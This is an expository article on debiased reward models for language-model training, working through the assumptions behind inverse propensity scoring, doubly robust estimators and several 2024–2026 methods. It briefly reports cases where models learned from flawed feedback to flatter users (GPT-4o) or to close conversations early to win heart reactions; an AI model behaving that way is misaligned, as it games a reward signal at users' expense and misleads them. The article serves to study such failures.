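# How Much Provable Unbiasedness in Preference Learning Depends on Untestable Causal Assumptions

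## What is a debiased reward model, and what must it assume?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's responses by how well people would like them. Developers train it on human feedback, then use its scores to train a language model or to pick the best of several responses. This feedback can misrepresent users' preferences because most users give none, those who do judge only what the system showed them, and a click need not mean approval. A debiased reward model is trained to correct for these problems. Several methods have proofs that their correction is exact on average. Each proof assumes a behaviour model, which describes how users' true preferences become recorded feedback, but the records contain no evidence about parts of that process.

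### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry loss

Most reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt x with two responses, a and b, and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the log-odds of picking a over b equal the difference of their rewards:

P(a over b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. If one response's reward is one unit higher, it has a 73% chance of being chosen, and if it is two units higher, the chance is 88%. To train the model, developers minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all comparisons. The loss on a single comparison is 0.31 when the model scores the chosen response one unit above the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores it one unit below. Because the formula uses only differences in reward, adding ten to the reward of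 every response to a prompt would not change the probabilities. Comparisons can therefore determine the gaps between responses to the same prompt, but not the level of their rewards.

When users rate responses one at a time, developers usually train a classifier. The loss is −y log r − (1 − y) log(1 − r), where y is 1 for a favourable rating and 0 for an unfavourable one, and r is the predicted probability of a favourable rating.

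The scores are then used to train the language model by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The language model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. A systematic error in a reward signal therefore trains the language model to produce more of the responses that the error overrates.

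### Why developers want to learn from user behaviour

Implicit feedback is the usual name for actions, such as clicks and copies, that developers read as signs of preference though nobody asked users to state one. A service can log these actions without paying annotators or interrupting users to ask for ratings. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore propose training reward models on implicit feedback.

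Cost is one motive for learning from user feedback. Another, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), is that expert annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, while ordinary users may care about other things. The team, at Meta, trained a classifier on a million messages from the company's chatbot to predict whether a user would react with a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts measured in live tests. Giving the classifier a weight in training then raised the rate of hearts by up to 28%. The coding-tool company Cursor distils billions of tokens of user interactions into reward signals, updates its model, runs a set of checks and deploys the result, all in about five hours.

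### Selection, confounding and measurement

Selection is the problem of who gives feedback. About 0.1% of the Meta chatbot's messages receive a heart, and Han and colleagues found that the hearts cluster in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI. Similarly, Wang and colleagues observe that users may copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy a line of open dialogue, whether or not they liked it. A developer who has recorded the topic of each conversation can correct for differences between topics.

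Selection is harder to handle when it depends on the opinion itself. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) surveyed 5,400 listeners of a Yahoo internet radio service, and 64.85% said their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. About 94% said they very often rate songs they love, against 36.5% for songs they feel neutral about. The listeners also rated ten songs drawn at random, and high ratings were many times rarer among these than among the songs they had chosen to rate. Marlin and colleagues do not treat that gap alone as proof, because a model richer than a plain comparison of rating distributions might explain it, and because listeners could steer their stations towards music they liked. But the gap and the survey answers together make a strong case that the ratings were missing not at random, meaning that whether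 a rating was missing depended on its value, even given the recorded features.

Confounding occurs when the same factor affects both what people see and how they rate it. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) gives the example of people who use hate speech, who are more likely both to read it and to rate it highly. The average rating of hateful text in a log will therefore exceed the average that the whole population would give it. A confounder that goes unrecorded is called a hidden confounder. In online shops, users' finances may be one. They affect users' feedback, most shops cannot record them, and a system that ignores them recommends cheap items too often, according to *Reconsidering Learning Objectives in Unbiased Recommendation with Unobserved Confounders* (Xiao, Chen and Wang, 2023). Chat assistants are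 especially exposed to hidden confounders because users write the prompts, so one person's purposes and tastes affect both the text they see and how they rate it.

Measurement concerns what the feedback means. Users of the Meta chatbot often gave a heart to close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. When Han and colleagues trained a version hardest for hearts, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and some of these responses ended conversations that the user had not finished. The classifier also penalised justified refusals. A perfectly representative sample of users would not have helped, because they would also send hearts when saying goodbye. OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal for GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The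 updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and the company began to withdraw it after three days. OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem, but it noted that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

A claim of unbiasedness can be correct but concern a different quantity from the one a reader has in mind. Cursor describes updating its code-completion model with an "unbiased estimate" computed from whether users accepted the suggestions they were shown. The proof of unbiasedness applies only to acceptance, so it doesn't establish whether the programmer was still happy with the suggestion an hour later.

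Methods differ in which of these problems they address. *CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, treats incorrect feedback and selective feedback as separate problems. It corrects for incorrect feedback with a model of how errors arise, and for selective feedback with weights.

### Inverse propensity scoring

Suppose an assistant has given 1,000 answers about code and 1,000 in casual chat. Users rated 500 of the code answers, 400 of them favourably, and 100 of the chat answers, 64 of them favourably. Suppose each rating honestly reports whether the user was satisfied. The developer wants to know how often users are satisfied over an even mix of code and chat, and this quantity is the estimand. An estimator is a rule for estimating it from data, and the estimator's bias is the difference between its average over repeated samples and the estimand.

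The raw favourable share is 464 out of 600, or 77%. This gives too much weight to code, which supplies half of the answers but five sixths of the ratings. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) corrects for this by weighting each rating by one over its propensity, here the probability that an answer of its kind receives a rating. Each code rating counts twice because half of the code answers have ratings, and each chat rating counts ten times because only a tenth of the chat answers do. The 400 favourable code ratings then stand for 800 satisfied users and the 64 favourable chat ratings for 640, which makes 1,440 out of 2,000, or 72%.

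In general, let yᵢ be 1 if answer i satisfied its user and 0 if not, let oᵢ be 1 if the user rated it and 0 if not, and let p(xᵢ) be the propensity given the recorded features xᵢ. The estimator is (1/N) Σ oᵢyᵢ/p(xᵢ), and the proof that it is unbiased takes one line:

E(oy/p(x) | x) = E(o | x) · E(y | x)/p(x) = E(y | x).

The first step splits the average of a product into a product of averages, which is valid if rating is independent of satisfaction among answers with the same features. The second step cancels E(o | x) against p(x), which is valid if the propensities are correct and nonzero. Averaging over the features then gives the estimand.

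*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) brought this estimator to recommender systems with a proof that seems to need fewer assumptions. The proof holds each user's opinion of each item fixed and treats only observation as random. If P is the true probability of observing a particular opinion, called its propensity, then weighting by 1/P makes the average unbiased, without any stated independence assumption. Independence matters again when P has to be estimated. Propensities are known when the system chooses at random what to show, but when users decide what to rate, the paper notes that propensities may depend on recorded features, on hidden ones such as a friend's recommendation, and on the rating itself. One of the paper's methods fits a logistic regression to the recorded features and assumes that, given those features, nothing else affects the propensity.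 Another lets the propensity depend on the rating, but it needs a small sample of ratings for randomly chosen items, which an ordinary log does not contain.

With the right propensities, the correction works well. Schnabel and colleagues built a complete table of film ratings, hid about 95% of it using probabilities they had set themselves, and estimated the errors of several rating predictors from the remainder. Two of the predictors had true average errors of 0.102 and 0.026. A plain average over the visible ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, reversing their order. IPS gave 0.102 and 0.026. However, the correction increases variance. In the code-and-chat log, a single chat rating moves the estimate five times as far as a code rating does.

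To train a reward model, developers replace y with the loss on each answer. The weighted loss then equals, on average, the loss they would have computed if every user had judged every answer. In this literature, "unbiased" usually describes that training loss. An unbiased loss does not guarantee an accurate reward model, because accuracy also depends on the amount of data and on how well the model can fit it.

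Copies and clicks are also difficult to learn from because they never record a dislike. Wang and colleagues treat a copy as the product of two hidden variables, a positive preference and a readiness to act on it. A user who doesn't copy a text may have disliked it, or may have liked it but had no use for it, so a method has to infer both the preference and the propensity to act from the same binary data.

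### The doubly robust estimator

IPS stands or falls with its propensities. The obvious alternative is to predict the verdict on every answer, rated or not, with an outcome model m(x), and to average the predictions. That approach stands or falls with the predictions. A doubly robust estimator combines the two:

(1/N) Σ ( m(xᵢ) + oᵢ(yᵢ − m(xᵢ))/p(xᵢ) ).

The doubly robust estimator starts from the predicted verdicts and adds the prediction errors on rated answers, with IPS weights. In the chat example, 64% of ratings are favourable, but a poor outcome model might predict 50%. The 100 ratings then contain 14 more favourable verdicts than predicted. At a weight of ten, that excess becomes 140 in 1,000, which raises the estimate from 50% to 64%. If the outcome model correctly predicts 64% but the developer mistakes the propensity for 0.2, the excess is zero, so the wrong weight has no effect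 and the estimate is still 64%. If both are wrong, the excess of 14 gets a weight of five instead of ten, and the estimate is 57%.

Let μ be the true satisfaction rate and π the true propensity at given features. If rating is independent of satisfaction given those features, the estimator's average error is (m − μ)(1 − π/p), which is zero when m = μ or p = π.

Lin and colleagues apply the idea to language models. They estimate the average response that readers would give to a new model's texts, using data from an experiment that assigned texts to readers at random. They prove that the doubly robust estimate is unbiased if either the assignment probabilities or the outcome model is correct. In one test, they used texts about the Hong Kong protests that readers had scored from 0 to 100, and corrupted the outcome model's training data by reversing the sign of every score. GPT-4 judged that this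 made texts from a method relying only on the outcome model significantly worse. Texts from the doubly robust method did not get worse, because the weighting part of that method still used the randomised experiment.

That protection came from the randomisation. The theorem counts an outcome model as correct only if it gives the average response that would result if the whole population read the text, which can differ from the average among those who chose to read and rate it. Without random assignment, Lin and colleagues need the outcome model's training data to record every confounder, and they concede that for text the full set is rarely known. Double robustness therefore protects a developer who fits one of the two models badly, but it doesn't help if satisfied and dissatisfied users with the same recorded features rate at different rates. In that case the chat estimate is 64% whatever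 the outcome model, as long as the developer uses the observed rating frequency of 0.1 as the propensity.

### Consistency, unconfoundedness and overlap

Lin and colleagues distinguish identification from estimation. An estimand is identified when the assumptions and the distribution of the observed data leave only one possible value for it. Estimation is the later task of computing that value from a finite sample. The standard conditions for identification in causal inference are consistency, unconfoundedness and overlap. Applying them to preference data means imagining that each user has a potential verdict on every prompt and pair of responses, including pairs the user never sees.

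Consistency requires that the logged verdict be the one the user would have given had an experimenter assigned that same prompt and pair. It fails if users encounter the same text in different ways that affect their verdicts, as when some rate a piece of code on sight and others after running it. It also fails if the texts that other people read change a user's verdict, which Lin and colleagues assume does not happen. Data can sometimes provide evidence about whether consistency holds. Marlin and colleagues had about 1,700 cases in which a listener had rated the same song in ordinary use and in their survey, and the two sets of ratings agreed well.

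Unconfoundedness requires that, among cases with the same recorded features, the potential verdicts be unrelated to which responses a user saw and to whether the user gave a verdict. This is the independence that the one-line proof of IPS used. Xiao and colleagues point out that it underlies both IPS and doubly robust methods in recommendation. They judge that it would hold only if the features included every factor that may affect users' decisions, and that nobody can examine it in many real systems. The obstacle is simple to state. A direct check would compare the opinions of users who rated with the opinions of similar users who did not, and the log lacks the second group. (A later section gives the formal proof that more of the same data cannot help.)

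Overlap requires that every relevant kind of case have some chance of appearing in the data with a rating. If chat users never rated anything, no reweighting of code ratings could make up for the missing chat ratings. For texts, Lin and colleagues require that anything the new language model might write had some probability of appearing in the experiment. They expect this condition to be easy to meet, since developers often train the model on similar texts beforehand. But long responses almost never recur word for word, so in practice overlap has to hold for features such as topic, length and tone, and the developer must then assume that nothing else about the text matters. Developers can at least partly detect a failure of overlap by checking the log for kinds of answers that nobody rated.

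There is also a tradeoff between unconfoundedness and overlap. Recording more about each user and conversation makes it more plausible that nothing important is missing, but it divides the log into smaller groups, and in many of them hardly anyone gave feedback.

### Two explanations of one log

The IPS figure of 72% in the code-and-chat example is right if, within each kind of answer, whether users rate an answer is unrelated to whether it satisfied them. Suppose instead that this holds for code but not for chat, where only 400 of the 1,000 answers satisfied their users, and satisfied users rate with probability 0.16 and dissatisfied users with probability 0.06. The expected chat ratings are then 400 × 0.16 = 64 favourable and 600 × 0.06 = 36 unfavourable, which gives the same log as before.

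| Chat answers | Rating unrelated to satisfaction | Satisfied users rate more often |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 640 | 400 |
| Their chance of rating | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Favourable ratings | 64 | 64 |
| Dissatisfied users | 360 | 600 |
| Their chance of rating | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Unfavourable ratings | 36 | 36 |
| Satisfaction with chat | 64% | 40% |
| Satisfaction overall, with code at 80% | 72% | 60% |

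A formula from Schnabel and colleagues for the bias caused by wrong propensities accounts exactly for the gap between 60% and 72%. Each satisfied user adds (P/P̂ − 1)/N to the error of the estimate, where P is the true propensity and P̂ the assumed one. The 400 satisfied chat users have a true propensity of 0.16 and an assumed one of 0.10, so together they add 400 × 0.6/2,000 = 0.12, or twelve points. Weighting the favourable chat ratings by 1/0.16 would have given the right answer. But the log shows only that a tenth of chat users rated, which is true in both columns of the table. Other combinations of rating probabilities and satisfaction also fit the log, and later sections show how much they can change the estimate.

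The usual error bars don't reflect this problem. The standard error of the 72% estimate, which measures how much it would vary from one sample of users to another, is about 2.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 67% to 77%. A log a hundred times as large would cut the standard error to about 0.26 points and narrow the interval to between 71.5% and 72.5%. If rating is unrelated to satisfaction, the larger log makes the estimate more accurate, because the only remaining error is sampling error. If satisfied chat users rate more often, in the proportions of the second column, the true figure is still 60%, and the larger log only makes the developer more confident in an estimate that is twelve points too high.

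## What do the unbiasedness theorems prove?

The methods in this section try to estimate the ideal loss, which a developer could compute only if every user had given a true verdict on every response. They replace it with a corrected loss, which uses only the recorded feedback and some probabilities describing how users behave. Their unbiasedness theorems prove that the corrected loss equals the ideal loss on average, on the condition that those probabilities are correct. Most of the proofs are a few lines long, and the algebra is sound. It is harder to judge whether the condition holds for real users, and the condition differs between methods.

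### Correcting mistaken feedback

*CausalRM* (Wang and colleagues, March 2026) trains reward models on clicks, copies and upvotes. To correct for mistaken feedback, it uses a loss that provably equals the loss on error-free labels. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with several of the same authors, derives a loss with this property step by step.

Let μ be the probability that a satisfied user's feedback comes out unfavourable, and ν the probability that a dissatisfied user's feedback comes out favourable. Both may vary from response to response. Let ℓ₁ be the ordinary loss if the true verdict is favourable and ℓ₀ the loss if it is unfavourable. The corrected losses are:

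- for favourable feedback, [(1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀]/(1 − μ − ν)
- for unfavourable feedback, [(1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁]/(1 − μ − ν)

Suppose μ is 0.2, ν is 0.1, and the reward model predicts a 70% chance of satisfaction. Then ℓ₁ is 0.357 and ℓ₀ is 1.204, and the corrected losses are 0.115 for favourable feedback and 1.325 for unfavourable feedback. A satisfied user gives favourable feedback 80% of the time, so the average corrected loss for such a user is 0.8 × 0.115 + 0.2 × 1.325 = 0.357, which equals ℓ₁, the loss on the true verdict. The average corrected loss also equals the loss on the true verdict for dissatisfied users, and for any prediction.

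The theorem in *CleanRM* has two conditions. The first, which few developers would doubt, is that μ + ν is below 1, meaning that satisfied users are more likely than dissatisfied ones to give favourable feedback. The second is that the formula uses the true values of μ and ν, which Pan and colleagues acknowledge generally cannot be identified from noisy feedback alone. For example, if 62% of the feedback is favourable, the true satisfaction rate is 62% if nobody makes mistakes, 65% if 10% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users give the wrong feedback, and 70% if 20% of each group do.

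To solve this, they collect a small set of clean labels (5% of the training data in their experiments). A second network predicts μ and ν for each response, and the method uses these to estimate the true label for each piece of noisy feedback. It then adjusts the network until the pairs of texts and estimated labels resemble the clean pairs as closely as possible. A further theorem shows that, under an additional identifiability condition, the predicted error rates converge to the true ones if the distribution of estimated labels given the text converges to the true distribution.

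In the experiments, Pan and colleagues added errors to the labels in three datasets, at rates that depended on the response. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average label. On HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people had scored for helpfulness, R² was −0.187 with the uncorrected loss, 0.291 with the best rival method and 0.343 with CleanRM. CleanRM's R² fell to 0.100 when it had to use a single error rate for all responses.

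With clean labels, a developer can therefore partly check an assumption about error rates, but must also make a new assumption about whose verdict counts as clean. Pan and colleagues suggest getting clean labels from expert audits or repeated annotation. But the Meta team that trained on heart reactions did so partly because experts and ordinary users may care about different things. If they do, an expert audit corrects the feedback towards the experts' preferences. Repeated annotation averages out careless mistakes but leaves any bias that the annotators share.

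In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) promise unbiased training on noisy comparisons without clean labels. Since several error rates can fit the same noisy data, such a guarantee needs some assumption about the errors in place of the clean labels, for instance that every comparison is equally likely to be wrong.

### Weighting by the chance of feedback

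CausalRM corrects for selective feedback by applying IPS to the loss. With o, y and p(x) as in the earlier proof for IPS, let z be the verdict in the log and L(z) the loss corrected for mistakes. Then

E(o·L(z)/p(x) | x, y) = [E(o | x)/p(x)] · E(L(z) | x, y) = ℓ(y),

where ℓ(y) is the ordinary loss on the true verdict. A loss that combines the two corrections in this way is unbiased under three conditions. The propensities must be correct, the error rates must be correct, and, among responses with the same features, whether users give feedback must be unrelated both to their verdicts and to their mistakes.

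The last condition is hard to reconcile with the problem CausalRM addresses. Wang and colleagues describe users who give feedback mainly on responses they feel strongly about. If two users read the same answer and only the delighted one votes, the propensity depends on the verdict, as in the second column of the code-and-chat table. A weight that depends only on the response is then wrong for both users.

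Estimating the propensities better doesn't solve this problem. *Doubly Calibrated Estimator for Recommendation on Data Missing Not At Random* (Kweon, 2024) argues that doubly robust methods often rely on badly calibrated propensities and outcome predictions, and proposes a way to calibrate both. If a propensity model is calibrated, users rate, for example, 10% of the items it gives a propensity of 0.1. Developers can check this because the log shows which items have ratings. In the chat example, however, a propensity of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated in both columns, yet the estimate of overall satisfaction in the second column is still twelve points too high.

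Wang and colleagues report that language models trained with CausalRM improved by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two benchmarks that test how safely models respond to harmful requests. These gains are evidence that the method is useful, but they don't show whether real users meet the third condition, since a model can become safer even if its reward is still somewhat biased.

### ImplicitRM and its four groups

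A log of copies records no dislikes for IPS to weight, so ImplicitRM, the method that Wang and colleagues proposed for implicit feedback, is designed to infer whether users were satisfied with the responses they didn't copy. In its behaviour model, a user copies a response if and only if the user is both satisfied and ready to act. These two conditions divide responses into four groups. A copied response must be in the group where both conditions hold, but an uncopied one could be in any of the other three.

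The table shows the groups for a response that satisfies half of its users, when 40% of all its users are ready to act. Under the behaviour model, satisfaction and readiness are independent given the text, so 20% of users (half of 40%) copy the response and 80% don't.

| Group | Copies the response? | Share of all users | Share of users who don't copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied and ready to act | Yes | 20% | 0% |
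| Dissatisfied and ready to act | No | 20% | 25% |
| Satisfied but not ready to act | No | 30% | 37.5% |
| Dissatisfied and not ready to act | No | 30% | 37.5% |

ImplicitRM trains one network to predict satisfaction, which becomes the reward model, and another to predict readiness. In each round, it uses their current predictions to compute the shares in the last column. It then treats those shares as fixed labels and updates both networks. The loss for the reward model is

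−w log r − (1 − w) log(1 − r),

where r is the predicted chance of satisfaction and w is the probability that the user was satisfied, given what the log shows. If the user copied the response, w is 1. If not, w is 0.375 in this example, so the loss treats an uncopied response as three-eighths liked and five-eighths disliked. The loss for the readiness network has the same form, with a label of 1 for a copied response and 0.25 for an uncopied one. Wang and colleagues derive both losses by maximising a lower bound on the probability of the observed log, a common technique for models with hidden variables.

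Theorem 3.2 of the paper proves that the reward model's loss is an unbiased estimator of the ideal loss if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. The proof averages w over the possible records. A fifth of users copy the response and get a w of 1, and the rest get 0.375, so the average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5, which is the true satisfaction rate. Because the loss is linear in w, its average is the same as if the developer had known each user's verdict.

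This theorem's premise is very strong, because anyone who knew the true group probabilities and the copy rate could calculate the satisfaction rate, which is what the reward model is supposed to learn. The theorem therefore shows that correct group probabilities lead to a correct loss, but not that training will find those probabilities. Copies identify only the product of satisfaction and readiness, so separating the two requires assumptions beyond the log, as the next section explains.

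The independence of satisfaction and readiness matters less than it might seem. Dissatisfied users never copy, whether or not they are ready to act, so their readiness affects neither the log nor w, which is correct as long as the satisfaction rate and the readiness of satisfied users are correct. A developer who uses ImplicitRM therefore relies mainly on the assumptions that nobody copies a response they dislike and that the model correctly estimates the readiness of users who like it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that misclicks would violate the first assumption and leave them to future work.

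### What the ImplicitRM experiments test

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three labelled datasets, HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4 scored the UltraFeedback responses for overall quality, and the PKU-SafeRLHF dialogues are labelled for how harmful they are. They converted each score to a favourable or unfavourable label, simulated which responses users would copy, and trained reward models on the simulated copies alone. They then measured R² on test data with the original labels.

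| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected loss | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| IPS | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| Best other rival | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets. The poor results for IPS and the doubly robust estimator are little evidence of how those methods perform where users give explicit ratings. Both require data on which users gave a verdict and what it was. To apply them to copies, Wang and colleagues had to count every uncopied response as disliked, so a satisfied user who didn't copy was recorded as dissatisfied. The next-best methods, which were designed for noisy labels or for data with confirmed positives and no confirmed negatives, came within 0.05 of ImplicitRM's R².

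The paper's appendix explains how the team simulated readiness, which determines how much the comparison reveals about selection. A user is ready to act with probability 1 if the true label is favourable and 0.5 if it is unfavourable. The team then hides or reveals copies at random until a chosen share of the favourable cases, α, appears in the log as copied. Readiness therefore depends on the true label, which violates the independence assumption in the paper's proof. This is harmless, because the log is the same whether or not a dissatisfied user was ready to act.

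A more serious limitation is that the simulation gives every favourable response the same chance of being copied, even though Wang and colleagues motivated ImplicitRM with the observation that users copy a good answer to a factual question much more readily than a good line of small talk. The experiments show that the method can learn from a log in which many satisfied users look dissatisfied. They provide little evidence about whether it can solve the harder problem of correcting for users copying some good responses more readily than others.

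When Wang and colleagues froze the readiness network so that it could no longer learn, R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.311 to 0.219. Given how they generated the data, the drop is more likely to have happened because the frozen network was stuck at the wrong values than because readiness varied across responses, as they conclude. Wrong values would lower accuracy even if the true readiness were the same everywhere, so the result is compatible with the reading above.

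ImplicitRM's advantage over the uncorrected loss also depended heavily on α. On UltraFeedback, its R² was about 0.65 higher when a tenth of favourable responses appeared as copied, but only 0.10 higher when nine tenths did. This is expected, because there are few errors to correct when almost every satisfied user copies.

Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train language models, and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged whether the responses were safe. A seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave safe responses on WildGuardMix 77% of the time when trained with the uncorrected reward model, 84% with the best rival and 88% with ImplicitRM. These reward models learned from PKU-SafeRLHF with simulated copies, so the result has the same limitation.

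### Sparse errors in comparisons

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) proved in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* that R³M, an earlier method for mistaken labels, is consistent, meaning that its error shrinks towards zero as the data grow. This guarantee differs from unbiasedness because a consistent estimator may still be biased in any finite sample. Unbiasedness doesn't ensure that an estimator is useful, since its estimates may vary too much.

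R³M starts from the Bradley–Terry model and gives every comparison i its own correction, δᵢ:

P(a over b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b) + δᵢ).

For an honest and careful annotator, δᵢ is zero. A large value means something other than the rewards determined the choice. Unrestricted corrections could fit any set of choices, whatever the rewards were, so the training loss includes a penalty of λ|δᵢ| for each comparison. If λ is large enough, most corrections stay at zero.

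R³M limits how much a surprising label can affect the model. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the model scores the chosen response one unit below the rejected one. Under the ordinary loss, this comparison pushes the reward difference towards the annotator's choice with a gradient of size 0.73, the probability the model gave the opposite choice. R³M sets δᵢ to 3.2, which raises the predicted probability of the recorded choice to 0.9 and reduces the gradient to 0.1. If the model already gives the recorded choice a probability above 0.9, δᵢ is zero and the ordinary loss applies.

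The theorem bounds the average squared error in the estimated reward gaps between the responses that annotators compared. If s of the n labels are corrupt and there are K combinations of prompt and response, this error is at most about (s + K)/n, ignoring constants. When s is no larger than K, the error has the same order as it would with clean data. The bound goes to zero only if the number of corrupt labels grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. If annotators mislabel a constant 5% of comparisons, s/n stays at 0.05 no matter how many comparisons the developer collects, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the error will vanish.

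Errors seem to be common in some published datasets. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a program that finds suspect labels by comparing them with a model's predictions, on five datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer and 6.1% in UltraFeedback, but 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, two large sets of human preferences. A flagged label may not be a mistake, because a person with unusual tastes can also disagree with the model's prediction. Even so, the two highest figures are hard to reconcile with an assumption that corrupt labels are sparse.

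In the same paper, Pan and colleagues propose SelectiveRM, which discards a chosen share of the labels, tending to drop those that conflict with the labels of similar texts. Its theorem gives an upper bound on the ideal loss over the labels that remain. The bound includes a term for the errors left among them, and nobody can compute that term without knowing the error rates. The theorem also guarantees nothing about the discarded cases, so a minority of users with honest but unusual preferences might disappear from the training data.

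Bukharin and colleagues found that R³M outperformed standard training on three simulated robot tasks, under each of three kinds of artificial error. In one kind, annotators choose at random with probabilities that depend on the reward gap, and noisier settings raise every comparison's chance of a wrong label. These errors are not sparse, so R³M can evidently help even when the conditions of its theorem don't hold. The theorem doesn't explain why it helped in this case or how far the benefit extends.

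### Features that users supposedly do not value

R³M also does not protect against a bias that affects most of the labels. If annotators consistently favour longer answers, a reward model that scores longer answers higher will fit their choices well, so the corrections δᵢ will not capture the bias. Other methods try to remove the effect of such features directly.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose one such method, also called CausalRM, in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. It splits the model's internal representation of a prompt and response into causal factors, which suffice to predict the reward, and non-causal ones. The aim is to stop the reward model from relying on shortcuts such as length or agreement with the user. The method does not involve weighting for selective feedback. Yang and colleagues report more robust reward models on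 mathematical and dialogue tasks.

A guarantee for this kind of correction needs an assumption about what annotators value. Suppose that annotators choose the longer of two answers 73% of the time, which in a Bradley–Terry model makes length worth one unit of reward. They may want the extra detail, or they may have skimmed both answers and taken length as a sign of effort, and their choices are the same either way. Removing the effect of length makes the reward more accurate if they skimmed, but less accurate if they wanted the detail, because the reward then undervalues it.

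Some parts of the problem can be tested. Longer answers usually contain more information, so developers can write pairs of answers that differ in length but have the same content, or the reverse, and measure how much each affects people's choices. These comparisons cannot establish whether an effect of length is a bias or a preference.

Flattery is a clearer example of this issue. Users may prefer an agreeable answer when they read it, and a log of their reactions would record that preference correctly. A developer who removes the effect of agreement changes the estimand from what users liked at the time to what they would endorse on reflection. The feedback contains no direct evidence about what they would endorse on reflection, though there may be good reasons to want to estimate it.

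### Causal preference optimisation

Lin and colleagues avoid much of this uncertainty by using randomised experiments. When they wrote in 2024, the public HuggingFace hub held thousands of datasets that give each text a numerical response from a reader, but fewer than 50 datasets of paired responses. Their method, causal preference optimisation (CPO), estimates readers' average response to a new language model's texts and trains the model to raise it, without a separate reward model.

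The estimate uses a form of IPS in which each text's weight is the probability that the new model would write it, divided by the probability that the experiment showed it. Suppose an experiment showed readers text A or text B with equal probability, and A scored 80 on average and B scored 30. A new model would write A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for A and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for B, and the weighted average is 0.5 × 1.8 × 80 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 30 = 75. This equals 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30, the average score that the new model's texts would receive.

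Weights become extreme when the new model favours texts that the experiment rarely showed. The doubly robust version, DR-CPO, reduces the resulting variance.

Here, unlike in CausalRM and ImplicitRM, random assignment makes the theorem's central condition true by design. But the theorem covers only the population from which the experiment drew its readers. The eventual system's users may differ from these crowdsourced readers, so applying the theorem to those users requires assuming that they would respond in the same way, which data from the readers alone cannot test.

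### Stated and unstated assumptions

Developers who leave the data uncorrected are still making assumptions. Wang and colleagues make this point about treating every uncopied response as disliked. In their behaviour model, the uncorrected loss is ImplicitRM with everyone's readiness fixed at 1. For the response that satisfied 50% of its users but was copied by only 20%, the reward model would learn a satisfaction rate of 20%. Pan and colleagues show that, when labels are mistaken, the uncorrected loss differs from the ideal one by an amount that grows with the error rates.

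The table sets out what each method assumes and whether its own training data could provide evidence against the assumption.

| Method | Key assumption | Could the training data refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected loss on copies | Every satisfied user copies | No |
| CausalRM (selective feedback) | Given the recorded features, giving feedback is unrelated to the verdict | No, though the data can expose propensities that don't match the observed rate of feedback |
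| CleanRM | The clean labels are users' true verdicts, and the estimated error rates are correct | In part: the clean labels can contradict the error rates but cannot validate themselves |
| ImplicitRM | The group probabilities are correct, and nobody copies a response they dislike | Hardly: the data rule out only a readiness below the observed copy rate |
| R³M | Corrupt labels are a vanishing share of the total | In part: scattered contradictions would count against it, but a shared bias would not |
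| CausalRM (unwanted features) | Users don't value the features that the method removes | No |
| CPO | Experimenters assigned texts to readers at random | In part: large differences between the groups of readers would count against it |

Developers have good reason to state what share of satisfied users they assume are ready to copy a response. Hardly anyone believes that every satisfied user copies, and colleagues can dispute and improve a stated figure. But the corrected estimate isn't necessarily closer to the truth. Suppose that 90% of satisfied users were ready to copy the response, but the developer's model assumed 40%. If 20% of all users copied it, then about 22% were satisfied. The uncorrected loss would estimate 20%, and ImplicitRM would estimate 50%.

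## Why can more feedback not settle how users behave?

A larger log reduces sampling error, but it cannot be used to distinguish between two behaviour models that predict the same frequencies of copies, ratings and choices. Statisticians call such models observationally equivalent. Proofs from several fields show that equivalent models are easy to construct, and these models can imply different conclusions about which response users prefer.

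### Copies reveal only a product

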